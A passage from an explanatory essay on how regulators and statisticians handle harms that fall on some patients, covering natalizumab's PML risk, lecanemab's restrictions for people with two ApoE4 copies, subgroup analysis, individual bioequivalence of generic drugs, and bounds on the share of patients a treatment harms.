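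No trial has compared patients inside the program with similar patients outside it, so the main evidence is the trend over time. Practical Neurology reports that the cumulative US rate of the infection rose from 0.27 per 1,000 patients in 2009 to 2.25 in 2015, then stayed almost flat and was 2.11 in 2023. The researchers, from Biogen and the software company Cytel, suggest that the rate leveled off because doctors had begun to use the improved risk estimates introduced in 2016.

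That is plausible, but the cumulative rate measures prevention poorly. It divides all cases to date by all patients ever treated, so old cases never drop out. If the rate stays flat while the number of patients grows, new cases are still occurring. *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* found only a modest fall in the overall rate almost four years after doctors began using antibody levels to assess risk. Because 84% of cases in controlled studies had occurred in patients with an antibody index above 1.5, such a small fall evidently means that some high-risk patients stayed on the drug.

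The global rate also leveled off around 2016, although TOUCH operates only in the United States. This suggests that antibody testing contributed more to the change than the US registration rules did. But the global rate, which Glenn and colleagues put at 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024, remains higher than the US rate. The program might explain part of the gap, but so might differences in patients' antibody levels, earlier drugs or length of treatment.

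Early diagnosis may save lives. Biogen's *Physician Information and Management Guidelines for Patients With Multiple Sclerosis Receiving TYSABRI* (2025) reports that of 839 patients with confirmed PML by August 2020, 112 had no symptoms of it at diagnosis. Survival was 92% in this group and 73% among the others. Early diagnosis may not explain all of this difference. Doctors followed patients for up to 24 months after diagnosis, so an infection found early had less time to do damage before follow-up ended. The patients without symptoms may also have had milder disease.

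The registry's most useful result may be that, among US patients with antibodies, those who received infusions about every six weeks developed PML much less often than those on the standard four-week schedule. In the main analysis, PML occurred in 3 of 1,988 patients on the longer schedule and 89 of 13,132 on the standard one. After adjustment for factors such as age and earlier use of immunosuppressants, the hazard ratio was 0.06, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22.

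Patients and doctors chose the schedule, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Safety and efficacy of extended versus standard interval dosing of natalizumab*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in PML. But its risk ratio of 1.09 had a confidence interval from 0.24 to 4.94, so the analysis could not rule out a large reduction in risk. Biogen still warns European doctors that the effectiveness of the longer dosing interval is not established.

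### Why patients and regulators accepted the risk

By 2006, the two-year results had shown that natalizumab slows the progression of disability. In the trial that compared it with placebo alone, about 29% of the placebo group had a lasting increase in disability within two years, against 17% of the natalizumab group. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 120 avoided such an increase during that time, while about one developed PML. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because an increase in disability is usually far less serious than PML, but many patients would accept the risk of PML for this benefit.

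Patients told the FDA's advisers this at the 2006 meeting. The speakers were people with multiple sclerosis and their relatives, including many who felt that the drug had helped and a relative of a patient who had died. *FDA and the Media* found that 13 of 44 major newspaper stories about the meeting quoted patients or relatives, and that the quotes in 10 of those 13 supported the drug's return. Those who testified may not have been typical of patients. Still, patients who know the danger can decline the drug, and the restricted program was meant to ensure that they know it.

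A 1 in 10,000 risk of a usually treatable condition ended the use of RotaShield, but regulators can accept a 1 in 1,000 risk for natalizumab because each patient stands to benefit more. Natalizumab is given to people who already have a disabling disease, whereas rotavirus vaccines are given to healthy infants, most of whom would never become seriously ill with the virus in a rich country.

The balance can change when better alternatives appear. Glenn and colleagues note that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, has similar effects to natalizumab on relapses and disability, with a PML risk that is orders of magnitude lower. This weakens the case for natalizumab much more in patients with high antibody levels than in those who remain antibody-negative.

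The FDA does not accept every serious risk that doctors offer to monitor. In December 2025, it declined to approve tolebrutinib, another multiple sclerosis drug, because of liver injury. One of 2,958 people who had taken it needed a liver transplant and died. In *Tolebrutinib liver safety*, Giovannoni (2026), who helped to lead one of the drug's trials and declares other conflicts of interest, urged the agency to reconsider and use a restricted program. He noted that no deaths or transplants had occurred since weekly liver tests began. The FDA acknowledged this record but considered the remaining risk unacceptable in a larger population. Even if all 2,958 people had been tested weekly from the start and none had died, the risk of death could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

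## Lecanemab and patients at higher genetic risk

Researchers identified the patients most at risk from natalizumab only years after its approval. With lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, the main trial already showed that one genetic group suffered much more harm than other patients. Regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all reviewed this trial but reached different decisions about that group.

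People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid beta in their brains. Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, is an antibody that attaches to the protein and reduces the clumps. In the trial, 1,795 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia received infusions of the drug or a placebo every two weeks. Doctors rated their memory, thinking and daily life on an 18-point scale, where higher scores mean greater impairment. After 18 months, the average score had risen by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with the placebo, so the decline was 27% smaller with the drug.

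The difference of 0.45 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.67, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Experts disagree about whether a difference this size matters to patients.

Lecanemab's main danger is ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities), a side effect in which brain scans show swelling or bleeding. Most cases cause no symptoms, but some patients have headaches, confusion or seizures, and a few die. In the trial, 12.6% of patients on lecanemab had swelling, compared with 1.7% on the placebo. Small bleeds occurred in 16.9% on lecanemab and 8.9% on the placebo.

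### Refusal and reversal in the European Union

In July 2024, the European Medicines Agency recommended against approval. Its *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024) explains that the agency's committee considered the benefit too small to outweigh the risk of serious harm. The committee was also concerned about ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People can inherit one copy from each parent, and ARIA was most common in patients with two.

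Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed limiting the drug to people with one copy or none. It reanalyzed the trial without the 274 participants who had two copies. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Leqembi (lecanemab)* (2024), 8.9% of the remaining patients on lecanemab had swelling, compared with 12.6% of all patients on the drug. In November 2024, the committee recommended approval for this restricted group.

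The fall from 12.6% to 8.9% looks modest because the excluded group was small. People with two copies made up 274 of the 1,795 participants, or 15.3%. If they made up the same share of the patients on lecanemab, their swelling rate, r, follows from

0.153 × r + 0.847 × 8.9% = 12.6%

r = (12.6% − 7.5%) / 0.153 ≈ 33%

So about one in three treated people with two copies had swelling. The exact figure is 46 of 141, or 32.6%, in the MHRA's *Public Assessment Report* from the UK medicines regulator, which breaks down the harms by number of copies:

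| Outcome within 18 months | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling, lecanemab | 5.4% | 10.9% | 32.6% |
| Swelling, placebo | 0.3% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Swelling with symptoms, lecanemab | 1.4% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| Small bleeds, lecanemab | 11.5% | 13.8% | 38.3% |
| Small bleeds, placebo | 3.8% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

The most serious cases were even more concentrated among patients with two copies. They were 16% of those on lecanemab but accounted for 13 of the 25 patients whose swelling caused symptoms and seven of the nine whose scans showed severe swelling.

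Sixteen committee members opposed the approval. In a statement attached to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report*, they argued that the benefit was limited, that the evidence for it came from a single trial, and that patients in the restricted group had also died. Three patients died with ARIA or large bleeds in the trial's extension, in which every participant received lecanemab. Two of them had two copies of ApoE4 and one had none. The dissenters added that controls on access can prevent ineligible patients from getting the drug but do not reduce its risks for eligible patients.

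The European Commission then asked the committee to consider new safety information. The committee reaffirmed its opinion in February 2025, and the Commission authorized the drug that April. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Leqembi* page, which lists a June 2026 change to the product information, the drug is still authorized only for people with one copy or none. Doctors must register every patient and order brain scans before treatment and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses.

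### The British and American decisions

The UK regulator's advisers could not recommend lecanemab in February 2024, but changed their advice after seeing more data. The regulator approved the drug that August, a month after the EU refusal, but excluded people with two copies because it considered the data insufficient to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for them. In November 2025, it also approved infusions every four weeks as maintenance treatment (Debbarma, 2025, *Eisai and Biogen report Leqembi's MHRA approval for Alzheimer's*). The patient leaflet still contained the genetic restriction in August 2026 (emc, *Leqembi 100 mg/mL concentrate for solution for infusion*).

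Approval does not guarantee access through the public health service. The Scottish Medicines Consortium's *lecanemab concentrate for solution for infusion (Leqembi®)* (2025) advises against using the drug in Scotland's National Health Service, even for the approved group.

In the United States, people with two copies of ApoE4 can take lecanemab. The FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023 and then received trial data showing this group's higher risk, as an FDA letter noted. When it gave full approval that July, it added a boxed warning about ARIA and strengthened its advice on genetic testing, according to Pink Sheet's *Eisai/Biogen's Leqembi*. Under the current label from Biogen and Eisai, doctors should test patients for ApoE4 before treatment and discuss the risks. Doctors should also tell patients that they can have the drug without being tested.

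In August 2025, after identifying six deaths from brain swelling early in treatment, the FDA (2025) called for all patients, whatever their genes, to have an additional scan before the third infusion. Four of the six patients who died had developed symptoms soon after that infusion, before their first scheduled scan. In July 2026, the agency also allowed patients to start treatment with weekly injections instead of infusions (Pinching (2026), in *FDA approves Leqembi Iqlik subcutaneous initiation dose for Alzheimer's disease*). Patients or caregivers can give these at home after training. The genetic warning remains, and people with two copies can still receive the drug.

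### Informed choice or exclusion

Supporters of informed choice can point out that two thirds of treated patients with two copies had no swelling, and that only about 3% had serious ARIA. Alzheimer's disease is fatal and gradually takes away people's independence. Two patients with the same risk may reasonably decide differently, depending on how much they value a few more months in the early stage of the disease.

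Alzheimer Europe (2024), a federation of patient associations, used this argument against the EU refusal. It said that patients and their families should be able to weigh the risks and benefits with their doctors, but it also said it would welcome a restriction excluding people with two copies. It therefore did not apply the argument to the patients in the greatest danger, whose interest in choosing for themselves is no weaker. The federation disclosed that Eisai and Biogen provided 1.56% of its income in 2023.

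The argument for excluding people with two copies of ApoE4 is that patients need to know the benefit as well as the risk to make an informed choice. Patients considering natalizumab can compare a known danger with a well-established benefit. For people with two copies of ApoE4, the evidence that lecanemab works is inconclusive. Those on the drug did slightly better on two measures of thinking and daily activities, but not on the main scale. If the drug doesn't help these patients, excluding them would spare many of them brain swelling without depriving them of any benefit.

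The US rules also allow patients to decide on treatment without knowing their genetic risk. For an untested patient, the best estimate of the risk of swelling is 12.6%. After a test, it would be about 5%, 11% or 33%, depending on the result. Some people may have good reasons to refuse the test. A person with two copies passes one to every child, so the result also gives information about the children's risk of Alzheimer's disease. An expert group advising the European agency raised this concern about mandatory testing. In Europe, a patient who refuses the test cannot have the drug.

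Exclusion also makes it harder to learn whether the excluded patients would benefit. The EU registry will follow everyone treated under the authorization, which excludes people with two copies. US patients could provide some evidence. Eisai's *LEQEMBI(R) Real-World LEADER Study Presented at AAIC(R) 2026* (2026) reports that 76% of 432 US patients stayed at the same stage of the disease over an average of 17 months and another 7% improved, with consistent results across ApoE genotypes. But the study had no untreated comparison group and included only people who had received at least seven infusions. Most swelling appears within the first seven doses, so the study leaves out patients who stopped early because of it.

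### How subgroup results mislead

The apparent lack of benefit in people with two copies may itself be a product of chance. In the restricted group, lecanemab reduced the decline by 0.58 points, compared with 0.45 in the whole trial. If d is the benefit for people with two copies, then roughly

0.153 × d + 0.847 × 0.58 = 0.45

d ≈ −0.27

The negative sign means that these patients declined slightly more with lecanemab than with the placebo. But there were only 274 of them, so the margin of error is about 0.56 points, which is the whole trial's margin of about 0.22 multiplied by √(1,795/274). The result is compatible with anything from a harm of about 0.8 points to a benefit of about 0.3. The European agency knew of no plausible biological explanation for a lack of benefit. Because of how the drug works, researchers had expected carriers of ApoE4 to benefit more than other patients.

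Trialists distrust such results because researchers usually examine many subgroups. Suppose that a drug works equally well in everyone, and that researchers test 20 unrelated traits, each at the 5% significance level. The chance that at least one trait will appear to change the drug's effect is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Combining traits creates even more opportunities for error. David Kent of Tufts Medical Center, whose talk appears in the National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), pointed out that 10 yes-or-no traits define over 1,000 subgroups and 20 define over a million. Most of these groups contain few patients or none.

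Trials can also miss real differences between subgroups. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves, the estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the estimate for the whole trial. The difference between the two estimates has four times the variance, because their variances add. Researchers therefore need four times as many patients to estimate that difference as precisely as the average effect. For a split of 15% and 85%, as in the lecanemab trial, they need almost eight times as many.

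The case for excluding people with two copies rests mainly on harm, for which the evidence is much stronger than the weak evidence that they don't benefit. Their swelling rate was about 24 percentage points higher than that of the other treated patients. That gap is almost six standard errors and would remain significant even after correcting for hundreds of comparisons. The rate also rose with each copy, and other drugs of this type carry the same genetic risk.

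### Grouping patients by predicted risk

Kent recommends dividing patients by their predicted risk of a bad outcome without the treatment instead of testing one trait at a time. Among patients with a certain type of heart attack who received only drugs, 6% died overall, but the rate was 1% in the quarter at lowest risk and 16% in the quarter at highest risk.

Suppose a procedure prevents a quarter of these deaths but kills 5 in every 1,000 patients. Among 1,000 average patients, it prevents 15 deaths and causes 5, a clear benefit. In the highest-risk quarter, it prevents 40 deaths per 1,000 patients and causes 5. In the lowest-risk quarter, it prevents 2.5 and still causes 5, so these patients would be better off without it.

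Kent found patterns like this in real trials. The DANAMI-2 trial of 1,572 heart attack patients compared clot-dissolving drugs with angioplasty, in which doctors open the blocked artery with a catheter. Angioplasty was better on average, and the benefit looked consistent when the researchers tested traits such as age, sex and diabetes one by one. When others grouped the patients by predicted risk, those at high risk benefited greatly, while those at low risk did slightly worse with angioplasty, though a slight harm in part of a trial this size could be due to chance. In a larger trial, more than 7,000 heart failure patients received either digoxin or a placebo. Digoxin reduced hospital admissions for heart failure by almost 15 percentage points in the highest-risk quarter but by only 2 points in the lowest-risk quarter, where total admissions rose, probably because of the drug's toxicity.

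This method produces fewer false findings because it replaces dozens of comparisons with one. Researchers can also calculate the risk scores without knowing who received the treatment, so they cannot choose a grouping that makes the results look interesting. A score that combines many traits separates patients more sharply than any single trait. Kent later led a group that developed this approach into guidance for trialists, the PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity).

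Kent acknowledged that the risk of a bad outcome is not the ideal basis for grouping patients. For lecanemab, a score that predicts how fast patients will decline might not identify those likely to have brain swelling. Sanjay Basu, who spoke at the same meeting, described how he and his colleagues modeled the benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment separately, then combined the models into one score of expected net benefit. European doctors simply exclude from lecanemab treatment anyone who has two copies of ApoE4, takes anticoagulants or has a scan showing more than four small bleeds, without combining these traits into a single estimate of risk.

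### The sceptics' reply

The statistician Frank Harrell thinks a treatment's relative effect is usually about the same for everyone, except in some cancers with particular molecular features (Harrell (2018), in *Viewpoints on Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect and Precision Medicine*). In his view, the absolute benefit varies mainly because patients start with different risks. Similarly, a diabetes drug that raises heart attack risk by the same ratio in every group causes more extra heart attacks in groups whose risk was already higher.

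Harrell therefore prefers to estimate one relative effect from the whole trial and apply it to each patient's own starting risk. He agrees with Kent that testing one trait at a time is misleading, but he objects to dividing patients into quarters by risk, because risk is continuous and the boundaries between the quarters depend on who happened to enroll. A separate estimate for each type of patient may remove some bias but is much noisier, so it improves predictions only if the differences between patients are large.

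As evidence, Harrell cites a review of 208 studies. If a treatment helped some patients much more than others, outcomes should usually vary more in the treated group than in the control group. On average, they varied slightly less. This is evidence against large differences in how patients respond to many treatments, but it does not rule them out. In the earlier example of eight people with depression, the treatment cures four and harms four but leaves the spread of outcomes unchanged.

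The bleeding rates in the lecanemab trial partly support Harrell. Small bleeds were 1.8 times as common with the drug as with the placebo in people with two copies, 1.6 times in those with one copy and 3 times in those with none. People with two copies did not have the largest relative increase, but they had the largest absolute increase, 17 percentage points, because they often have small bleeds even without the drug.

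By the same reasoning, a doctor should assume that people with two copies get roughly the average benefit unless there is strong evidence against it. This weakens the argument that the drug does nothing for them, but their greater risk remains. A patient with two copies would weigh an expected benefit of about 0.45 points against a 9% risk of swelling with symptoms. For patients with one copy or none, that risk is below 2%.

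## Generic drugs and the attempt to guarantee equivalence for each patient

No patient could take both lecanemab and a placebo over the same 18 months, so the trial could only compare groups of people. A company testing a generic drug, however, can give the same volunteers the original product in one week and the copy in another, and measure how much of the drug reaches their blood each time. In 1997, the FDA proposed using such studies to show that a generic matches the original in individual patients as well as on average, but it later abandoned the idea.

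Tablets with the same active ingredient can differ because fillers, particle size and manufacturing affect how much of it the body absorbs. In the 1970s, a change of filler in the epilepsy drug phenytoin led to poisonings, according to a history of the field by the consultancy BEBAC. One maker of digoxin, a heart drug, mixed its ingredients by rolling a drum across the floor, and the drug content of its tablets varied from 10% to 156%. Even careful companies can produce unexpected differences, and *Statistical issues in bioequivalance* (Senn, 2001) describes two inhaled powders of the asthma drug formoterol, both from the same company, that differed fourfold in potency.

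### Average bioequivalence

A generic company usually doesn't repeat the original clinical trials. Instead, it shows that its product is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the body absorbs the drug from both products at a similar rate and to a similar extent. In a typical study, 12 to 30 healthy volunteers take both products in random order, with a long enough break for the first dose to leave the body. Researchers take frequent blood samples and calculate each person's exposure, which is the area under the curve of blood concentration over time. They also compare the peak concentrations.

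The researchers then estimate the ratio of mean exposure with the generic to mean exposure with the original. The generic passes if the 90% confidence interval for this ratio lies between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because 0.8 is 1/1.25. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so a generic that truly delivers 125% of the original's exposure passes at most 5% of the time.

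The rule is stricter about averages than it looks, because the whole confidence interval must fall within the limits. In a study of 24 people whose exposure to the same product varies by about 20% from one dose to the next, the estimated ratio must be between about 88% and 113%.

But the rule doesn't limit how far an individual patient's ratio can be from the average. Suppose that half of all people absorb 30% more of the drug from the generic than from the original, while the other half absorb 23% less. The two changes cancel, so the ratio of the geometric means is 100%. If a study includes 12 people of each kind and their exposure varies by about 15% from dose to dose, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 113%. The generic passes, although every patient's own ratio is outside the limits.

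Real products are unlikely to divide people into such distinct groups. In *Consideration of Individual Bioequivalence*, Anderson and Hauck (1990) calculated what happens when the ratio of generic to original exposure varies more smoothly from person to person. The following table gives the share of people whose average exposure with the generic is between 80% and 120% of their exposure with the original. The correlation measures how well a person's exposure to one product predicts their exposure to the other.

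| Variation in exposure between people | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| 30% | 87% | 63% | 51% |

In all nine cases, exposure to the two products has the same mean and spread across the population. Yet in the last case, only about half of people would have similar exposure after switching. Anderson and Hauck considered such values realistic. A standard study does not show which case applies, because each volunteer takes each product only once. If someone absorbs 20% more from the generic, the cause may be a lasting difference between the products in that person or ordinary variation between doses.

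### Starting a drug and switching to another version

Anderson and Hauck argued that the right kind of equivalence depends on the patient's situation. When a patient starts a drug, the doctor doesn't yet know how that person will respond to either version, so comparing the products across the population is reasonable. Equal means are still not enough, because exposure might vary more with the generic, so they preferred population bioequivalence, which requires the whole distribution of exposure to be similar.

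A patient may have taken the original drug for months, at a dose the doctor adjusted until it worked. If a pharmacist then replaces it with a generic, this patient needs the two products to give a similar exposure in their own body, which Anderson and Hauck called individual bioequivalence. The FDA later distinguished between prescribability, which concerns a patient's first prescription, and switchability, which concerns a change from one product to another.

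### Counting people instead of comparing means

In the early 1980s, the FDA suggested a rule based on individual results, which required at least 75% of the volunteers to have an exposure with the generic between 75% and 125% of their exposure with the original. Applying the rule meant treating the share of volunteers in a small study as the share of all patients. If 15 of 20 volunteers meet the requirement, researchers can be 95% confident only that at least 54% of the population would. An FDA task force recommended dropping the rule.

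Anderson and Hauck kept the idea of counting people but added a proper statistical test. The regulator first chooses an acceptable range for a person's ratio, such as 80% to 120%, and the minimum share of the population that must fall within it. The researchers count the volunteers within the range, then calculate the probability of finding at least that many if the true share were exactly the minimum. If this probability is below 5%, the generic passes.

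With 20 volunteers, at least 19 must be within the range if the minimum share is 75%, and all 20 must be if it is 80%. To show that at least 90% of people are within the range, a study needs 29 volunteers who are all within it, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The same calculation applies to a drug trial in which nobody is injured.

Passing the test supports a claim about the share of patients, such as "95% confidence that at least 75% of patients would have a similar exposure with both products". Average bioequivalence also comes with a confidence level, but it concerns a ratio of means, which does not imply any particular share of patients. The claim about patients still does not identify those whose exposure would differ, so a patient who is about to switch could have up to a 1 in 4 chance of being one of them.

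Anderson and Hauck could count people in this way because each volunteer's exposure to both drugs can be measured. For most treatments, individual harm can't be observed because each patient has only one outcome. But each measured ratio contains random variation, which makes the test harder to pass than it should be. If exposure varies by 20% from dose to dose, even comparing the original drug with itself would give a ratio outside 80% to 120% almost half of the time.

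The test also needs many volunteers unless the products are very similar. If 95% of people are truly within the range and the minimum is 75%, a study with 25 volunteers has an 80% chance of passing. If 90% are truly within the range and the minimum is 80%, it needs 93 volunteers for the same chance. Anderson and Hauck had little sympathy for complaints about the number of volunteers required, and argued that researchers should decide what they want to show before choosing a study's size.

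In a study of 18 volunteers, the original investigators called two versions of the antibiotic erythromycin bioequivalent. But only five of the volunteers had ratios between 82% and 118%, so the data showed only that at least 12% of people would be in that range.

### The FDA's combined criterion

The FDA published its first draft on individual bioequivalence in December 1997. It did not adopt the count of people. Its method, in the final form given in FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001), combines means and variances in one number:

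[(μT − μR)² + σD² + (σWT² − σWR²)] / σWR² ≤ 2.49

T stands for the generic (the test product) and R for the original (the reference). All quantities refer to the logarithm of exposure, on which a standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to variation of about 20%. The three terms in the numerator measure different ways in which a generic can differ from the original, and the FDA included an allowance for each in the limit:

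| Term | What it measures | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| (μT − μR)² | Squared difference between the two products' means | (ln 1.25)² = 0.050 |
| σD² | How much the difference between the products varies from person to person | 0.03 |
| σWT² − σWR² | How much more a person's exposure varies from dose to dose with the generic than with the original | 0.02 |

The denominator, σWR², is the dose-to-dose variance of the original within one person. If the original already varies a lot, patients are used to fluctuations, so the criterion tolerates a larger difference. To avoid imposing very strict limits on drugs with little variation, the FDA replaced σWR² with 0.2², or 0.04, whenever σWR was estimated to be 0.2 or less. The limit is the sum of the allowances divided by this constant:

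(0.050 + 0.03 + 0.02) / 0.04 ≈ 2.49

The idea is to compare switching from the original to the generic with taking the original again. For a generic exactly at the limit, the typical difference between the two products in one person is about 1.5 times the typical difference between two doses of the original.

The generic passes if a 95% upper confidence bound on the criterion is no higher than the limit. This rule has the same form as a Seldonian safety test, where g is the criterion minus 2.49.

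### How the terms offset each other

Only the second term, σD², concerns individual patients. The FDA estimated that if σD is about 0.17, which matches the allowance of 0.03, some 20% of people have average ratios outside 80% to 125% even when the means are equal. But the criterion limits only the total. If the means and the dose-to-dose variances are equal, σD² can reach the full allowance of about 0.1, which makes σD 0.32 and puts about 48% of people outside that range. A criterion meant to protect individual patients could therefore accept a generic that differs noticeably from the original in nearly half of them.

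The third term is a difference, so it becomes negative if the generic varies less than the original. A steadier generic could then compensate for a shifted mean or for large differences between patients. Suppose that the original's dose-to-dose standard deviation is 0.2:

| Generic | Ratio of means | σD | Dose-to-dose standard deviation of the generic | Criterion | Within the limit of 2.49? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
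| A | 140% | 0 | 0.2 | 2.83 | No |
| B | 140% | 0 | 0.1 | 2.08 | Yes |
| C | 120% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.08 | No |
| D | 120% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.33 | Yes |

Generic B delivers 40% more of the drug than the original to every patient. It would almost certainly fail the test of average bioequivalence, but it meets the new criterion because the excess is consistent. A patient whose doctor had carefully adjusted the dose of the original would get too much of the drug after switching to Generic B.

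The 2001 guidance therefore also required the estimated ratio of means to fall between 80% and 125%. This excludes generic B unless a study's estimate falls within that range by chance, but generic D can still pass. About 53% of people would have ratios outside that range with generic D, and its low dose-to-dose variation does not help them. The extra requirement also applied only to the estimate, without a confidence bound.

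### Why the FDA gave up the criterion

The FDA had some evidence that the difference between two products can vary from person to person. *Bioequivalence Studies*, the FDA's release of the data behind the 1997 draft, covers 12 drugs that volunteers had taken repeatedly. For seven of them, at least one data set gave an estimate of σD, the measure of this variation, above 0.15, which the agency considered large.

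However, σD is hard to estimate because researchers subtract the variation between doses from the variation between people, and both estimates are uncertain. Suppose a generic does not differ from the original in any person, and 24 volunteers take each product twice. If exposure varies by 30% from dose to dose, about a quarter of such studies would still give an estimate above 0.15. Since the FDA examined several data sets for some drugs, a few high estimates are not surprising. *Subject-by-formulation interaction in bioequivalence* (2000), by the agency's working group, acknowledged that variability and sample size affect the estimates, and called for more data before firm conclusions are drawn about how common or important such differences are.

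Studies of individual bioequivalence were also more demanding, because volunteers had to take at least one of the products twice. The FDA preferred four doses per person, two of each product. According to the agency's tables, a drug with a dose-to-dose standard deviation of 0.23 and a σD of 0.1 needs 26 volunteers (52 doses) to show average bioequivalence in a two-dose study, and 30 volunteers (120 doses) to show individual bioequivalence in a four-dose study. For very variable drugs, individual bioequivalence required fewer volunteers and fewer doses. At a standard deviation of 0.5, it required 32 volunteers and 128 doses, compared with 110 volunteers and 220 doses for average bioequivalence, because its limit widens with the original drug's variability.

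The trade association of brand-name drug companies opposed the change. Its *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000) reported that a detailed review of the literature had found no clinical evidence to justify the extra burden. It also warned that letting the terms offset each other might do the public more harm than good. The association's members would have borne some of the cost, but its complaint about the evidence was fair, because the FDA had shown only that blood levels might differ in some people and had not shown that patients who switched became ill.

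The 2001 guidance kept average bioequivalence as the usual standard and allowed companies to use the other approaches in some cases. *Individual bioequivalence revisited* (2001) argued that the individual criterion still had advantages for some products, and expressed hope that data from repeated-dosing studies would settle the open questions. The draft of FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) described individual bioequivalence as "not currently used in the regulatory setting". Population bioequivalence remained in use mainly for laboratory tests of products such as nasal sprays.

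In May 2026, the agency finalized the new guidance, which replaced the 2001 guidance. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*, reports that the final version gives recommendations on average and population bioequivalence. For generic drugs, FDA recommends the average approach in *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), issued at the same time.

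### Senn's objection

Senn doubted that regulators should require individual bioequivalence, however well they could measure it. A company can also get its own version of an existing drug approved by running full clinical trials. AstraZeneca did this with formoterol, which Novartis already sold, and presumably did not have to prove that patients could switch between the two products. Doctors also switch patients between different drugs without such proof. Senn saw no reason to demand more of a generic, since a bioequivalence study is only meant to avoid repeating expensive trials.

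He also argued that a patient who switches usually runs a smaller risk than one who is starting treatment. Suppose that each product gives 90% of patients an acceptable exposure, and that 85% of patients would have one with both. A new patient has a 90% chance of doing well on either product. A patient who already does well on the original has a chance of

0.85 / 0.90 ≈ 94%

of also doing well on the generic. Approving the generic even helps some patients. Another 5% do well only on the generic, so the share of patients with at least one suitable product rises from 90% to 95%.

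For a patient who is already stable, though, the relevant comparison is between staying on a product that works and taking a 6% chance that the new one will not. Senn accepted that some patients could lose by switching. But he held that regulators only permit doctors to prescribe a drug and do not require them to, and that governments could protect stable patients by forbidding insurers to force a switch. This argument is convincing if patients can stay on their old product, but less so where a pharmacist can make the switch, the situation that concerned Anderson and Hauck.

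Senn raised a further problem for both kinds of equivalence. If the ratio between two products differs from person to person, the average ratio depends on who takes part in the study, so a result from healthy volunteers might not apply to patients, who may be older or absorb drugs differently. Studying healthy people makes most sense if the ratio is about the same in everyone, but then a separate test of individual bioequivalence is unnecessary.

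### Drugs with a narrow safety margin

Differences in exposure matter most for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which the effective and dangerous concentrations are close together. Too little warfarin, for example, fails to prevent blood clots, and too much can cause serious bleeding. The FDA notes that doctors adjust warfarin doses in steps of 10% to 25%. A generic that delivered 20% more than the original could have the same effect as an unplanned dose increase.

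For these drugs, volunteers still take each product twice, as in the abandoned method. Under the 2022 draft, the generic has to pass three tests. One is the ordinary requirement that the 90% interval lie between 80% and 125%. Another is a stricter test of the mean, which keeps the idea of scaling the limit to the original's variability:

(μT − μR)² / σWR² ≤ (ln Δ)² / σ₀²

Here Δ and σ₀ are constants. The FDA's 2012 warfarin draft set them at 1.11 and 0.1, as quoted by Krishna, in *FDA scaling for NTIDs*, a post on an industry forum. With these values, the limits on the true ratio depend on the original as follows:

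| Dose-to-dose standard deviation of the original | Limits on the ratio of means |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% to 105% |
| 0.10 | 90% to 111% |
| 0.15 | 85% to 117% |
| 0.20 | 81% to 123% |

Under the scaled test, the less a patient's exposure normally varies, the closer the generic must be to the original. When the standard deviation is above about 0.21, the ordinary limits are stricter, so the scaled test adds nothing. Krishna asked what the scaled test achieves for a narrow-margin drug with high variability. The FDA describes warfarin's variability as low to moderate.

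The third test compares how consistent the two drugs are from dose to dose. The generic's dose-to-dose standard deviation, divided by the original's, must have an upper confidence limit below 2.5. In a study of 24 people, a generic with an estimated standard deviation up to about 75% higher than the original's would pass. Because consistency is tested separately, a generic can no longer make up for a shifted mean by being steadier than the original.

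The final guidance adds detail on the scaled test for narrow-margin drugs, according to the FDA notice that announced it, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). The companion guidance on generics also recommends that study participants take each product twice.

None of the three tests limits σD, although researchers can estimate it with the four-dose design. Suppose that a warfarin generic has the same mean as the original, and that σD and both dose-to-dose standard deviations are 0.1. In a study of 24 people, the 90% interval would typically run from about 95% to 105%, so the generic would pass easily. Yet for about 29% of patients, the average ratio of generic to original would fall outside 90% to 111%.

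## Treatment rules that limit the share of people harmed

Researchers can compare two tablets in the same person, but they can't do this with most treatments. Statisticians have proposed treatment rules that limit how many people a treatment harms, even though nobody can tell which people those are.

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, describe a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The trial result would be the same in both cases, as in the earlier example of eight people with depression.

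Mueller and Pearl argue that the difference matters to patients. Suppose the drug also relieves pain for a while. If it has no other effect, everyone in pain has a reason to take it. If it kills one patient in ten and saves another one in ten, people with mild pain may refuse it, while people in unbearable pain may accept the risk.

### Bounds on the harm rate

Suppose a share p0 of patients recover without a treatment and a share p1 recover with it. The treatment harms those who would recover only without it. They are among the patients who would recover untreated, so the harm rate is at most p0. They are also among the patients who would not recover with the treatment, so the harm rate is also at most 1 − p1.

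The lower bound comes from the average effect. Patients who recover either way count toward both p0 and p1, so

p1 − p0 = share who benefit − share harmed

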